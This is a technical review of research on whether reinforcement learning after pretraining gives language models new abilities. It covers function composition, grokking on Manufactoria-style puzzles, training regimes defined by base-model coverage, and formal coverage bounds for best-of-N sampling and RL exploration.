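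RL on pairs of functions also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before RL, the most common failure was ignoring the nesting altogether, and this remained true after RL on single functions and after fine-tuning on pairs. RL on pairs eliminated that failure. Most of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function, in answers that otherwise handled the nesting correctly.

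With many attempts per problem, the starting model caught up with the RL model on problems with one or two functions, much as in the crossover studies. On problems with five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems would average these two patterns and could hide the RL model's growing lead on the hard ones.

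### Long runs and sudden jumps

Nvidia's ProRL project tests whether unusually long RL runs produce new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions, where the starting model did poorly. Such gains were not typical of ProRL as a whole. Wu and colleagues counted more problems that the model could no longer solve after training than problems it could newly solve.

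Long runs also need intervention. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related Nvidia report, describes a run whose score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply when training continued with the same settings. In other cases, scores stopped improving while the model suddenly drifted much further from its reference copy. The developers responded with hard resets, which replace the reference copy with a more recent model and clear the optimiser's record of past updates.

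Sun and colleagues wanted cleaner evidence than a large mixture of training problems can give. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write a small program in a notation the researchers invented. The program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one at the end and choose the robot's route. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It counts as correct only if it passes every test.

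Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO produced no learning, because a group of attempts with no successes gives no training signal. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. The model learned a little, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

Training succeeded when Sun and colleagues used the partial reward as a warm-up and then switched to the strict one. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 further steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, meaning sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

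The flat phase probably involved more learning than the curve shows. Each step included 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so 450 steps amount to about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 346 correct programs. Most of these would be the only success in their group, and GRPO reinforces such successes most strongly.

Training on some kinds of easier puzzles could replace the partial reward. After some basic exercises, training on puzzles about recognising colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, but training on a similarly difficult family that treats the colours as binary digits did not. The success rate on one harder family stayed at zero even with the partial reward.

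### Whether the answers were out of reach

Yuan and colleagues' strongest evidence for this premise is the widening gap with five functions. Their results with two and three functions are much weaker evidence. The starting model could already solve most two-function problems given enough attempts, which is why RL on them could begin. Its 5% accuracy with three functions means that correct answers there were not especially rare.

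RL may also have partly restored a behavior that the first training stage suppressed. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code, and fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function examples may have taught it to expect only one function. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise a related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. In a large pretrained model, they argue, learning to compose is hard to separate from amplifying patterns of composition that pretraining already supplied.

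The zero success rate in DELTA is stronger evidence, although that model had also already been post-trained. If the model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still have been about 0.02%. At that rate, ordinary GRPO would have found one success every six or seven steps. The GRPO run made no progress, so successes were either rarer than that or too infrequent to be useful.

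Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules shorten strings. For example, if "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only chains of such single steps. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, and the hardest test problems needed more single steps than fit within that limit.

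The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts absent from its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts started to become more common only after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps from around 12,500.

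With a higher length limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, so the result shows only that RL added a shorter procedure. That is still expansion under the conditions of the test, but it is a weaker claim than saying RL enabled the model to solve problems it had no way to approach.

### Whether RL did the work

All of these experiments gave RL some help. Yuan and colleagues taught the single functions by supervised fine-tuning, and in DELTA, Sun and colleagues needed a partial reward or carefully chosen easier puzzles. Neither addition in DELTA shows the model a correct program, so the solutions still came from the model's own attempts. The premise holds if "RL alone" means RL without demonstrations of the composed solution, but at least on the Manufactoria puzzles, it fails if the phrase means RL with only a strict pass/fail reward.

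A sceptic might expect fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers to work as well as RL, since both reinforce successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why it may not. Suppose n of G rollouts succeed, and some particular step occurs in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all rollouts that contain the step gives a total with the same sign as

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n).

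GRPO encourages or discourages a step based on the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. For example, if an invalid step occurs in 2 of 4 successes (50%) and 9 of 12 failures (75%), the difference is −25 percentage points, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to repeat the step from the two successes. In the string-shortening experiment, fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid.

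Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar contrast with questions about invented people. Some facts were in the model's training data and others only in the prompt, and the hard questions required both. Fine-tuning directly on the hard questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations, such as the occupation of someone's business partner. Accuracy fell to 18% when a chain included a relation that no training question had used. RL did much better on those chains if the model had first learned to recall facts and to read them from the prompt as separate skills. If the model had instead been fine-tuned on the hard questions, RL added almost nothing.

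*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. The researchers gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. They taught some models to work forwards through the operations, some to work backwards, and some to do either.

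RL brought the models that could use both methods to at least 95% accuracy, mainly because they learned which method suits which problem. Models that could use only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% and barely improved on the problems that method didn't suit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, even though working backwards uses only arithmetic that the models could already do.

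Their runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, which may have been too short, but longer runs wouldn't necessarily have helped. The wrong method still solved some problems, so RL could reward it without the model ever trying another. In Qu's experiments, even models that performed every operation reliably could fail to improve when they never produced a complete solution during RL. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the operations made substantial gains possible.

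### How far the skill transfers

Yuan and colleagues tested transfer with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as adding 32 and 42 to make 74. They taught one model both the string functions and simple Countdown problems, then used RL only on strings. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. With RL on single string functions, accuracy reached only about 20%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown practice failed completely.

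Surprisingly, practice on strings helps with arithmetic. But the model could already solve some of the three-number problems before this practice, and the comparison used average accuracy, so the model may simply have become more reliable, perhaps by working through several steps more carefully.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied RL on Countdown, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Their models generalised to problems with more numbers than those in training and to unseen tree shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. This suggests that a model gradually learns to combine steps, and that the difficulty of a combination depends on more than the number of steps.

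Sun and colleagues found that skills learned through RL transferred widely, but with a clear limit. They trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate training problems for features such as gravity, a moving container or several balls. After RL, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It also handled somewhat harder versions of the training problems. But it still solved almost no problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball on a perfectly periodic path.

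An earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, *OMEGA* (2025), showed much weaker transfer in mathematics. RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but models mostly failed when a problem required combining two of them. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training without composed problems, which matches their own result for single functions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball model also trained only on separate features. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine, because the model can put two pieces of simulation code together, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea about how its parts relate. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed problems also improves the individual skills.

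### Larger models and agents

Tests from 2026 extend some of these findings beyond artificial languages. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then set a length limit too short for this method to solve most problems. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts.

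The model also learned something more general than a list of shortcuts. It correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required that step. Because "Y xor Y" is always false, the step resembles the shortcuts the model had practised, which also removed parts with a constant value.

*Composition-RL* (2026) used larger models and ordinary mathematics problems. It joined problems in pairs so that the answer to the first became an input to the second, then tested the models on chains of three.

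| Model size (parameters) | RL on separate problems | RL on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Training on pairs clearly improves scores on longer chains at all four sizes. But the scores are averages over eight attempts, and the models without this training already solved many of the chains. The results therefore support transfer from pairs to longer chains, but leave open whether the trained models produced any answers they could not have produced before.

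RL may expand what models can do more when they work with tools. An agent that has to find one fact before it can search for the next needs several rounds of interaction, and repeating a shorter attempt many times doesn't replace them. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success for k attempts with up to T rounds each. They found that the RL agent's lead over the base model grew as k increased, the opposite of the crossover in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. This is the most direct evidence so far that the crossover may not apply to agents, although it comes from a single study.

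### Whether recombination counts as new

The main objection to this view is that the base models already had the component skills. Before RL, Yuan's model had learned every function, and the string-shortening model had learned every rule. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that RL refines existing patterns of reasoning, sometimes with large gains, without creating entirely new behaviour.

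Yuan and colleagues reply that people learn in the same way, citing the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire new cognitive skills by combining old ones until the combination becomes automatic. If recombination never counts as new, very little of what people learn does either. Abdulsalam and colleagues draw a similar comparison with chess experts, who learn to treat familiar groups of pieces as units, and with mathematicians, who turn long derivations into reusable lemmas.

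The reply answers the objection in its general form, which would rule out too much. Every computer program consists of elementary operations, so the objection would imply that any model able to write each operation can already write every program. Even when a model knows the parts, most of the difficulty can lie in combining them. With 25 functions, there are 625 ordered pairs and almost 10 million sequences of five.

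This argument is less convincing as a defence of the string experiment, because the prompt lists the functions and their order, so the model doesn't have to search through those millions of sequences. The model needs one general procedure, starting with the innermost function and working outwards, which pretraining on code may well have taught. The DELTA and circuit experiments are better evidence of new ability because the model had to find a useful combination itself.

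The dispute is partly about definitions. If expansion means making answers reachable within a practical number of attempts, the DELTA result qualifies, regardless of where the component skills came from. Whether RL can also supply a missing skill is a factual question, and even the optimists are cautious about it. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that a model must have the basic skills before RL, but they consider random exploration an inefficient way to discover complex ones from scratch.

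## The view that the result depends on what the base model lacks

Yue and colleagues tested RL on mathematics and code, which pretraining data cover well, while Yuan and colleagues tested it on invented functions, which pretraining can't have covered. A third group of researchers thinks this difference explains most of the disagreement, because what RL adds depends on what the base model lacks.

### Controlling depth and context

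Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, which gave them complete control over the training data. A program creates a network of quantities that depend on one another through simple arithmetic, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. One problem describes the schools in three invented cities and asks how many public high schools Evervale City has. The model must work out that Westhaven City has 8 schools, deduce from this that Evervale has 16 medical schools, and then solve 2x + 18 = 22.

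A problem's depth is the number of arithmetic operations in it, and its context is the story. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate quantity is also right.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges, the easiest within the pretraining range and the hardest with 17 to 20 operations.

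RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems within the pretraining range, whichever range of problems it trained on. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on problems deeper than the pretraining range, by up to 42 points. These included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were deeper than any in that RL run. The reward soon stopped rising when Zhang and colleagues used the easiest or the hardest range for RL.

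They conclude that RL extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the RL problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. They recommend problems that the model fails with one attempt but solves with many, and suggest repeating the selection as the model improves.

The first condition is partly the same ceiling effect as on easy benchmarks. It explains why RL adds no coverage on familiar tasks, but not why some RL models can no longer solve problems that their base models could.

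Another experiment kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of deeper problems in pretraining. A larger share always gave a better model after RL. But the gain from RL itself was largest when the deeper problems made up 20% of pretraining, at over 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest problems, and was smaller at 50%. A large gain from RL can therefore mean that the base model was only moderately prepared.

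### How much exposure a new context needs

To test transfer between contexts, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems of every depth and added a small share of school problems with only two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at all depths. RL failed to teach the model to solve deeper school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% the model learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

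The exposure a model needs in pretraining depends on how deep the examples are and on which problems are used in RL, so this 1% is not a general threshold. In a separate experiment, where the school problems in pretraining covered every depth, 0.1% was enough for RL on zoo problems alone to improve results on school problems. When pretraining instead included 1% of two-operation problems, RL produced little transfer if school problems made up 1% or less of the RL data. Raising their share of that data to 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

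It is also unclear whether the share or the number of tokens matters. One percent of this pretraining corpus is about 100 million tokens, which would be a tiny fraction of a large commercial model's training data.

### Moving compute to mid-training

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and RL. Mid-training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Their version of RL takes 10: 2 to generate the token, 2 to run the reference copy and 6 to update the model. An RL run with N problems, r attempts per problem and L tokens per attempt therefore costs as much as mid-training on

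T = (5/3) × N × r × L

tokens. With their settings of 6 attempts and 2,048 tokens, a single RL problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

Mid-training and RL both used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems in that range, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split was best. Zhang and colleagues report that combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

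That advantage depends on the budget and the measure. On the hardest problems, the mixture with 80% RL had the best pass@128 at a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but RL alone was best at 8.4 billion and above. The budget formula also leaves out the worked solutions that mid-training needs, which are unavailable for many real tasks.

### Two axes and three regimes

Zhang and colleagues could define the edge of competence by counting operations. Qu proposes two measurements that could in principle apply to any task. The first, full-solution support, is whether the base model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates it by pass@k at the largest affordable k. The second, primitive coverage, is whether the model can carry out each step when it doesn't have to combine them. The tester gives the model the correct intermediate state, tells it which operation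 to perform and records its success rate q_j on step j. The score for problem x is that of its weakest step,

c(x) = min_j q_j(x),

because one unreliable step can block the whole solution.

A model can do well on the second measurement and badly on the first. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its number of blocks. If a model gets each of 20 blocks right 70% of the time, independently, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts.

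The two measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Whole solutions | Primitive skills | Expected result of RL | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Available | Available | Pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Available | Both rise if RL finds successes, neither if it doesn't | Practice at combining steps, easier problems first, hints or partial rewards |
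| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | Missing or unreliable | Little or no gain | Mid-training, SFT or distillation to supply the skill |

In the remaining combination, the model solves whole problems but fails tests of the skills they supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may be using a different method, recalling memorized answers or taking a shortcut, or the skill tests may be faulty.

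### One task in all three regimes

Qu's own experiments use the same task in all the regimes. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 47120, F and then G gives 71204 and then 01204. Applying G first and then F gives 71207. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and every intermediate string must be correct.

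Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training and then applied the same RL to all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three models:

| Supervised training before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed chains | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
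| F and G, plus 300 mixed chains | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

The model trained only on F is acquisition-limited, since it can't perform G at all. After it is taught G, it performs both skills perfectly on single-step tests but still never produces a correct chain, so RL has no success to reinforce. This is the extreme case of the composition-limited regime. With 100 examples of mixed chains, the model occasionally succeeds, and RL then raises both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300, it is in the amplification regime, where RL mainly makes the model more reliable.

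The full results support the first axis better than the second. Qu tested 18 checkpoints across the three models. RL improved all nine that had already solved at least one test problem, but only one of the nine that had solved none. That one was the Gemma model whose rare successes appeared on the training problems. Full-solution support therefore correctly predicts whether RL helps in 17 of 18 cases, while the ability to perform both operations separately does so in only 13.

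Three of the exceptions are models that learned F and were then trained on 300 mixed chains, but never on G alone. They almost always failed single-step tests of G but used it correctly within some chains, so the tests missed a skill the models had. RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that these experiments don't show that primitive coverage adds predictive power.

Knowing the primitive skills seems to affect how much practice a model needs at combining them. After 100 mixed chains, RL could help all three models that had learned G separately but none of the three that hadn't.

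Cheng and colleagues' experiments with invented people also support the second axis. RL nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned its two skills separately, but barely changed models that had reached similar accuracy by practising combined questions. The gain persisted at 512 attempts per question. But similar accuracy doesn't imply similar coverage, so the model with separate skills may also have had more occasional successes for RL to build on.

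A model's ability to perform steps separately may also be the wrong thing to measure. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on data sets that contained string-shortening steps about equally often, but in one data set the steps appeared in shorter runs. RL produced far fewer useful shortcuts from the model trained on the shorter runs. Qu suggests that future work should measure how well a model selects and connects its skills.

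### Whether the regime is known before training

A pass rate of zero before RL doesn't settle whether RL can succeed, as the Gemma model shows. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no question with a count. They trained small models on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only another tool works. RL had to teach the models to switch tools after the key failed a few times.

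Let q_i be the chance that one attempt at problem i switches tools and wins, and N the number of attempts in a group. The expected number of groups containing such a success is

S = Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^N],

where the sum runs over all groups in the RL run. Across 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave an even chance of learning to switch. With about 10, one run in ten succeeded, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Runs near the threshold usually learned the switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none.

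The regime therefore depends on the training budget as well as the base model. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

This also shows why small tests miss useful successes. At a success rate of 0.001, getting 35 successes takes about 35,000 attempts on average, or 2,200 groups of 16. Qu's test before RL used 9,600 attempts per model. But the threshold of 35 is specific to this game, and some changes to the training method doubled or tripled it. The largest of these models had only 85 million parameters.

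*What Broke & Why* gives a simpler rule of testing the base model once and expecting RL to help on tasks where it succeeds roughly 20% to 80% of the time. That range is a reasonable guide to efficient training, but it is too strict as a limit on what RL can learn. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a model that initially produced a target film quotation in about 3.5% of attempts made little progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% failed to learn it.

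Predicting which individual problems will improve is much harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models on competition mathematics problems that the base models rarely solved. Independent training runs from the same base model mostly improved on the same problems, but the correlation in which problems improved was only 0.25 between the two base models. These findings on natural problems strongly support the claim that the result depends on the base model.

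But measurements available before training explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other. The base model's own success rate was among the weaker predictors, perhaps partly because Duan had selected problems where that rate was always low. The gains of a single existing RL model trained from the same base predicted a new run's gains better than all the advance measurements combined. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) similarly argues that how a task's reward changes during training provides information that a single test of the starting model does not.

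So a trainer can estimate in advance whether RL will find enough successes to start learning, but cannot predict nearly as well which hard problems it will solve. Late jumps like the one in DELTA make prediction even harder. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows mathematically that large gaps in difficulty between training problems can cause these jumps.

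### Tasks without a clean list of steps

Qu's second axis requires a list of the steps in a solution. But a hard mathematics problem may have several solutions with different steps, and the hard part may be an idea that isn't on any list of routine skills. For such tasks, Qu suggests giving the model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If a short opening helps a lot, the model can probably carry out the later steps but can't reach them on its own.

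A training method based on the same idea already works on natural problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems that it had almost never solved. Some copies of each problem included the opening of a known solution for the model to continue. With this help the model sometimes succeeded, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the opening. The resulting model solved about 10% more of the hard problems than one trained with standard RL, and the method did not require dividing the solutions into primitive skills.

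When the team mixed in easier problems, which the model already solved about 30% of the time, the model progressed quickly at first but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on hard problems alone. The team attributes this to interference, in which RL keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards and not on the rest.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a different result on a synthetic task. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model never found a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each. Methods that reward intermediate progress or encourage variety didn't help. Adding graphs with five branches of five points to the training data did help, and the model eventually solved the large graphs too.

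The likely reason is that small and large graphs require the same search procedure, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. Most of the controlled evidence for the conditional view comes from tasks whose easy and hard versions share a procedure, and from models with at most 4 billion parameters, so it probably overstates how useful RL on easier problems would be for general mathematics. The choice of easier problems mattered even on the graphs. After training that included graphs with only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the large graphs before answering.

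## Which measure of a base model predicts the gain from RL

A pretraining team has to choose between candidate models before it knows how RL will turn out. It could pick the model with the lowest loss, the highest first-try accuracy or the widest coverage. Duan found that measurements taken before RL poorly predict which individual problems it will fix, but the team only needs to rank whole models, which is easier. When these measures rank the models differently, theory and most of the experiments support choosing by coverage rather than first-try accuracy. The evidence on loss is more mixed.

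### Two models with the same loss

Suppose every task has one correct answer. Model A gives it a probability of 0.1 on every task. Model B gives it 0.5 on 90% of tasks and about 0.00000005 on the other 10%. A's average log loss on the correct answers is 2.30. B's is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 16.8, which is also 2.30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-try accuracy (average of p) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
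| Loss (average of log 1/p) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Pass@32 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Attempts needed per success (average of 1/p) | 10 | about 2 million |

B is far ahead with one attempt, but A overtakes it by the 22nd attempt. The measures disagree because they give different weight to the tasks that B almost never solves. Those tasks hardly affect first-try accuracy. In the loss, each counts 24 times as much as one of B's easy tasks, and in the average of 1/p, about ten million times as much.

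With groups of 16 rollouts, RL would get a signal from 81% of A's groups on every task, but from only about one in 1.2 million of B's groups on the hard tasks. A could in principle reach 100% with RL. A team that selected on first-try accuracy would instead choose B, which RL can bring to 90% at best unless practice on the easy tasks carries over to the hard ones.

The average of 1/p has a weakness too, because it can change greatly when the likely result of RL does not. If B's probability of success on the hard tasks were 10,000 times lower, the average would rise from 2 million to 20 billion, but no realistic RL run would find a success in either case. Pass@k avoids this problem because it is close to zero on any task where a success would typically take far more than k attempts.

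### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn the idea into a formal measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) = P[ π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], with x ∼ μ and y ∼ π_D(·|x).

Here x is a prompt drawn from a distribution μ, and y is a complete answer drawn from π_D, the source of the training data. The trained model is π̂, and N is a number of attempts. The ratio inside the brackets is the source's probability of writing the answer divided by the model's. Cov_N is therefore the share of the source's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the source is. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

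If the source in the example always answers correctly, the ratio for A is 10 on every task. The ratio for B is 2 on the easy tasks and about 20 million on the hard ones. The KL divergence, which is the mean of the log ratio, is 2.30 for both. The coverage profile differs between A and B because it describes the tail of the distribution. At N = 32, Cov_N is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

The profile matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With a pass/fail reward, its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues replace π_D with a distribution π_T over good answers to the task. They prove that when best-of-N draws a number of samples proportional to N, it falls short of π_T's average reward by an amount proportional to Cov_N(π_T ‖ π̂). A low profile is therefore sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, and they show that it is also necessary.

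This helps only if the training data contains good answers. If the source is right 10% of the time and Cov_{N/10}(π_D ‖ π̂) = ε, best-of-N has an error of about 10ε. A model can match its source perfectly and still have no coverage of a task that the source never solves.

### Why next-token training improves coverage

Loss does put a limit on the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e),

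but the limit is very loose. To guarantee an error of ε, it requires roughly exp(KL/ε) attempts. With a KL of 2.30 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion attempts, whereas model A gets there with 22. The KL in this formula also covers the whole answer and generally grows with its length, even if the loss per token stays low. The predicted number of attempts then grows exponentially with length.

Models do much better than this in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL rose in proportion to the length of the answers, but the coverage profile didn't rise. They also found that KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL did at large N.

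The simplest example is a biased coin that lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average. If the training set has 500 flips, there is a 61% chance that none of them are heads, and the best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence is infinite because it rules out something that can happen, but it still covers 99.9% of what the coin produces.

Next-token training maximizes the total log-probability of the training examples. A model π that gives an example N times less probability than the true source π_D does loses log N on that example, or about s·n·log N in total if this happens on a share s of n examples. The model can recover only a limited amount by giving other examples more probability than the source does. The average of π(y|x)/π_D(y|x) over the source's own answers is at most 1, so no fixed model is likely to beat the source by much on a large sample.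 A model with poor coverage therefore can't be the best fit unless what it misses barely appears in the training set.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors, the best-fitting model has

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) × (log M(ε)/n + ε) + (log M(c log N) + log(1/δ))/n

for the most favourable ε. M(a) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a in log-probability, and c is a constant. The first part shrinks as N grows, so coverage at a large number of attempts is easier to learn. The second part is the price of rare events, as with the coin. Answer length does not appear explicitly, which is the sense in which coverage generalises faster than loss. For large linear models, Chen and colleagues replace length with a measure of how many tokens are really uncertain given the text before them, usually a small minority.

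The proof assumes that some model in the class matches the source exactly, that N is at least 8, and that training finds the best fit. It also treats the data as prompts with answers, which resembles SFT more than pretraining on web pages.

### Selecting and training for coverage

Chen and colleagues propose several changes to ordinary practice. The easiest to adopt is a tournament between checkpoints. A team compares each checkpoint with every rival and measures the share of held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. It then keeps the checkpoint whose highest share against any rival is lowest.

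In the example with N = 32, B never gives an answer 32 times the probability A gives it, but A gives an answer 32 times B's probability on 10% of tasks, so A wins. With N = 5, B beats A on 90% of tasks and loses on 10%, so B wins. The team therefore has to decide how many attempts matter before selecting a model. In the graph experiments, the tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than selection by KL did.

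A second proposal is to divide each batch's gradient g by λ + ‖g‖, where λ is a small constant, before each training step. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the coverage guarantee gets worse as answers get longer, and Chen and colleagues show that coverage itself can get worse too. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with the length of the answer, which forces a low learning rate, and at that rate the model learns other prompts too slowly. Dividing the gradient this way removes the dependence on length. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, does something similar for each parameter separately, so Chen and colleagues speculate that current practice may already provide part of the benefit.

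The third proposal changes decoding. After generating each token, the model takes a small training step that makes that token more likely, then restores its original parameters when the answer ends. Combined with token-by-token training, this also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the answer's length. Chen and colleagues prove the results on gradients and decoding only for linear models with fixed features, and turning these results into a method for large models would take considerably more work.

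### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so its connection with coverage doesn't automatically extend to RL. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL are unclear. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, address part of the problem by separating two costs, the number of answers an algorithm samples and the number of rewards it asks for. They define a coverage coefficient

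C = max π*(y|x) / q(y|x),

where q is the base model, π* is the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, and the maximum is over all prompts and answers. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can't exceed e^(1/β).

Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model. Such an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth as many answers as there are possible answers, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

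min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) },

where d is the number of features the model uses. The proof hides one good answer among a great many bad ones. The algorithm can search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes exponentially long in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

The bound assumes that training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, and that the algorithm learns an answer's features only by sampling it. The bound is also severe only when the penalty is weak. The middle term is about 150 at β = 0.1 and about 70 billion at β = 0.02. The construction has a single prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems to learn from. In practice, easier problems are one of the main ways to overcome poor coverage, as the DELTA puzzles showed.

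SpannerSampling, an algorithm from Foster and colleagues, draws many answers from the base model but requests a reward only if an answer's features differ enough from those of earlier answers. Poor coverage still increases the number of samples it needs, which grows with C, but not the number of rewards. That would be valuable where checking an answer requires an expert or an experiment. It would help much less for mathematics and code, where checking an answer takes little compute and generating one takes a lot.

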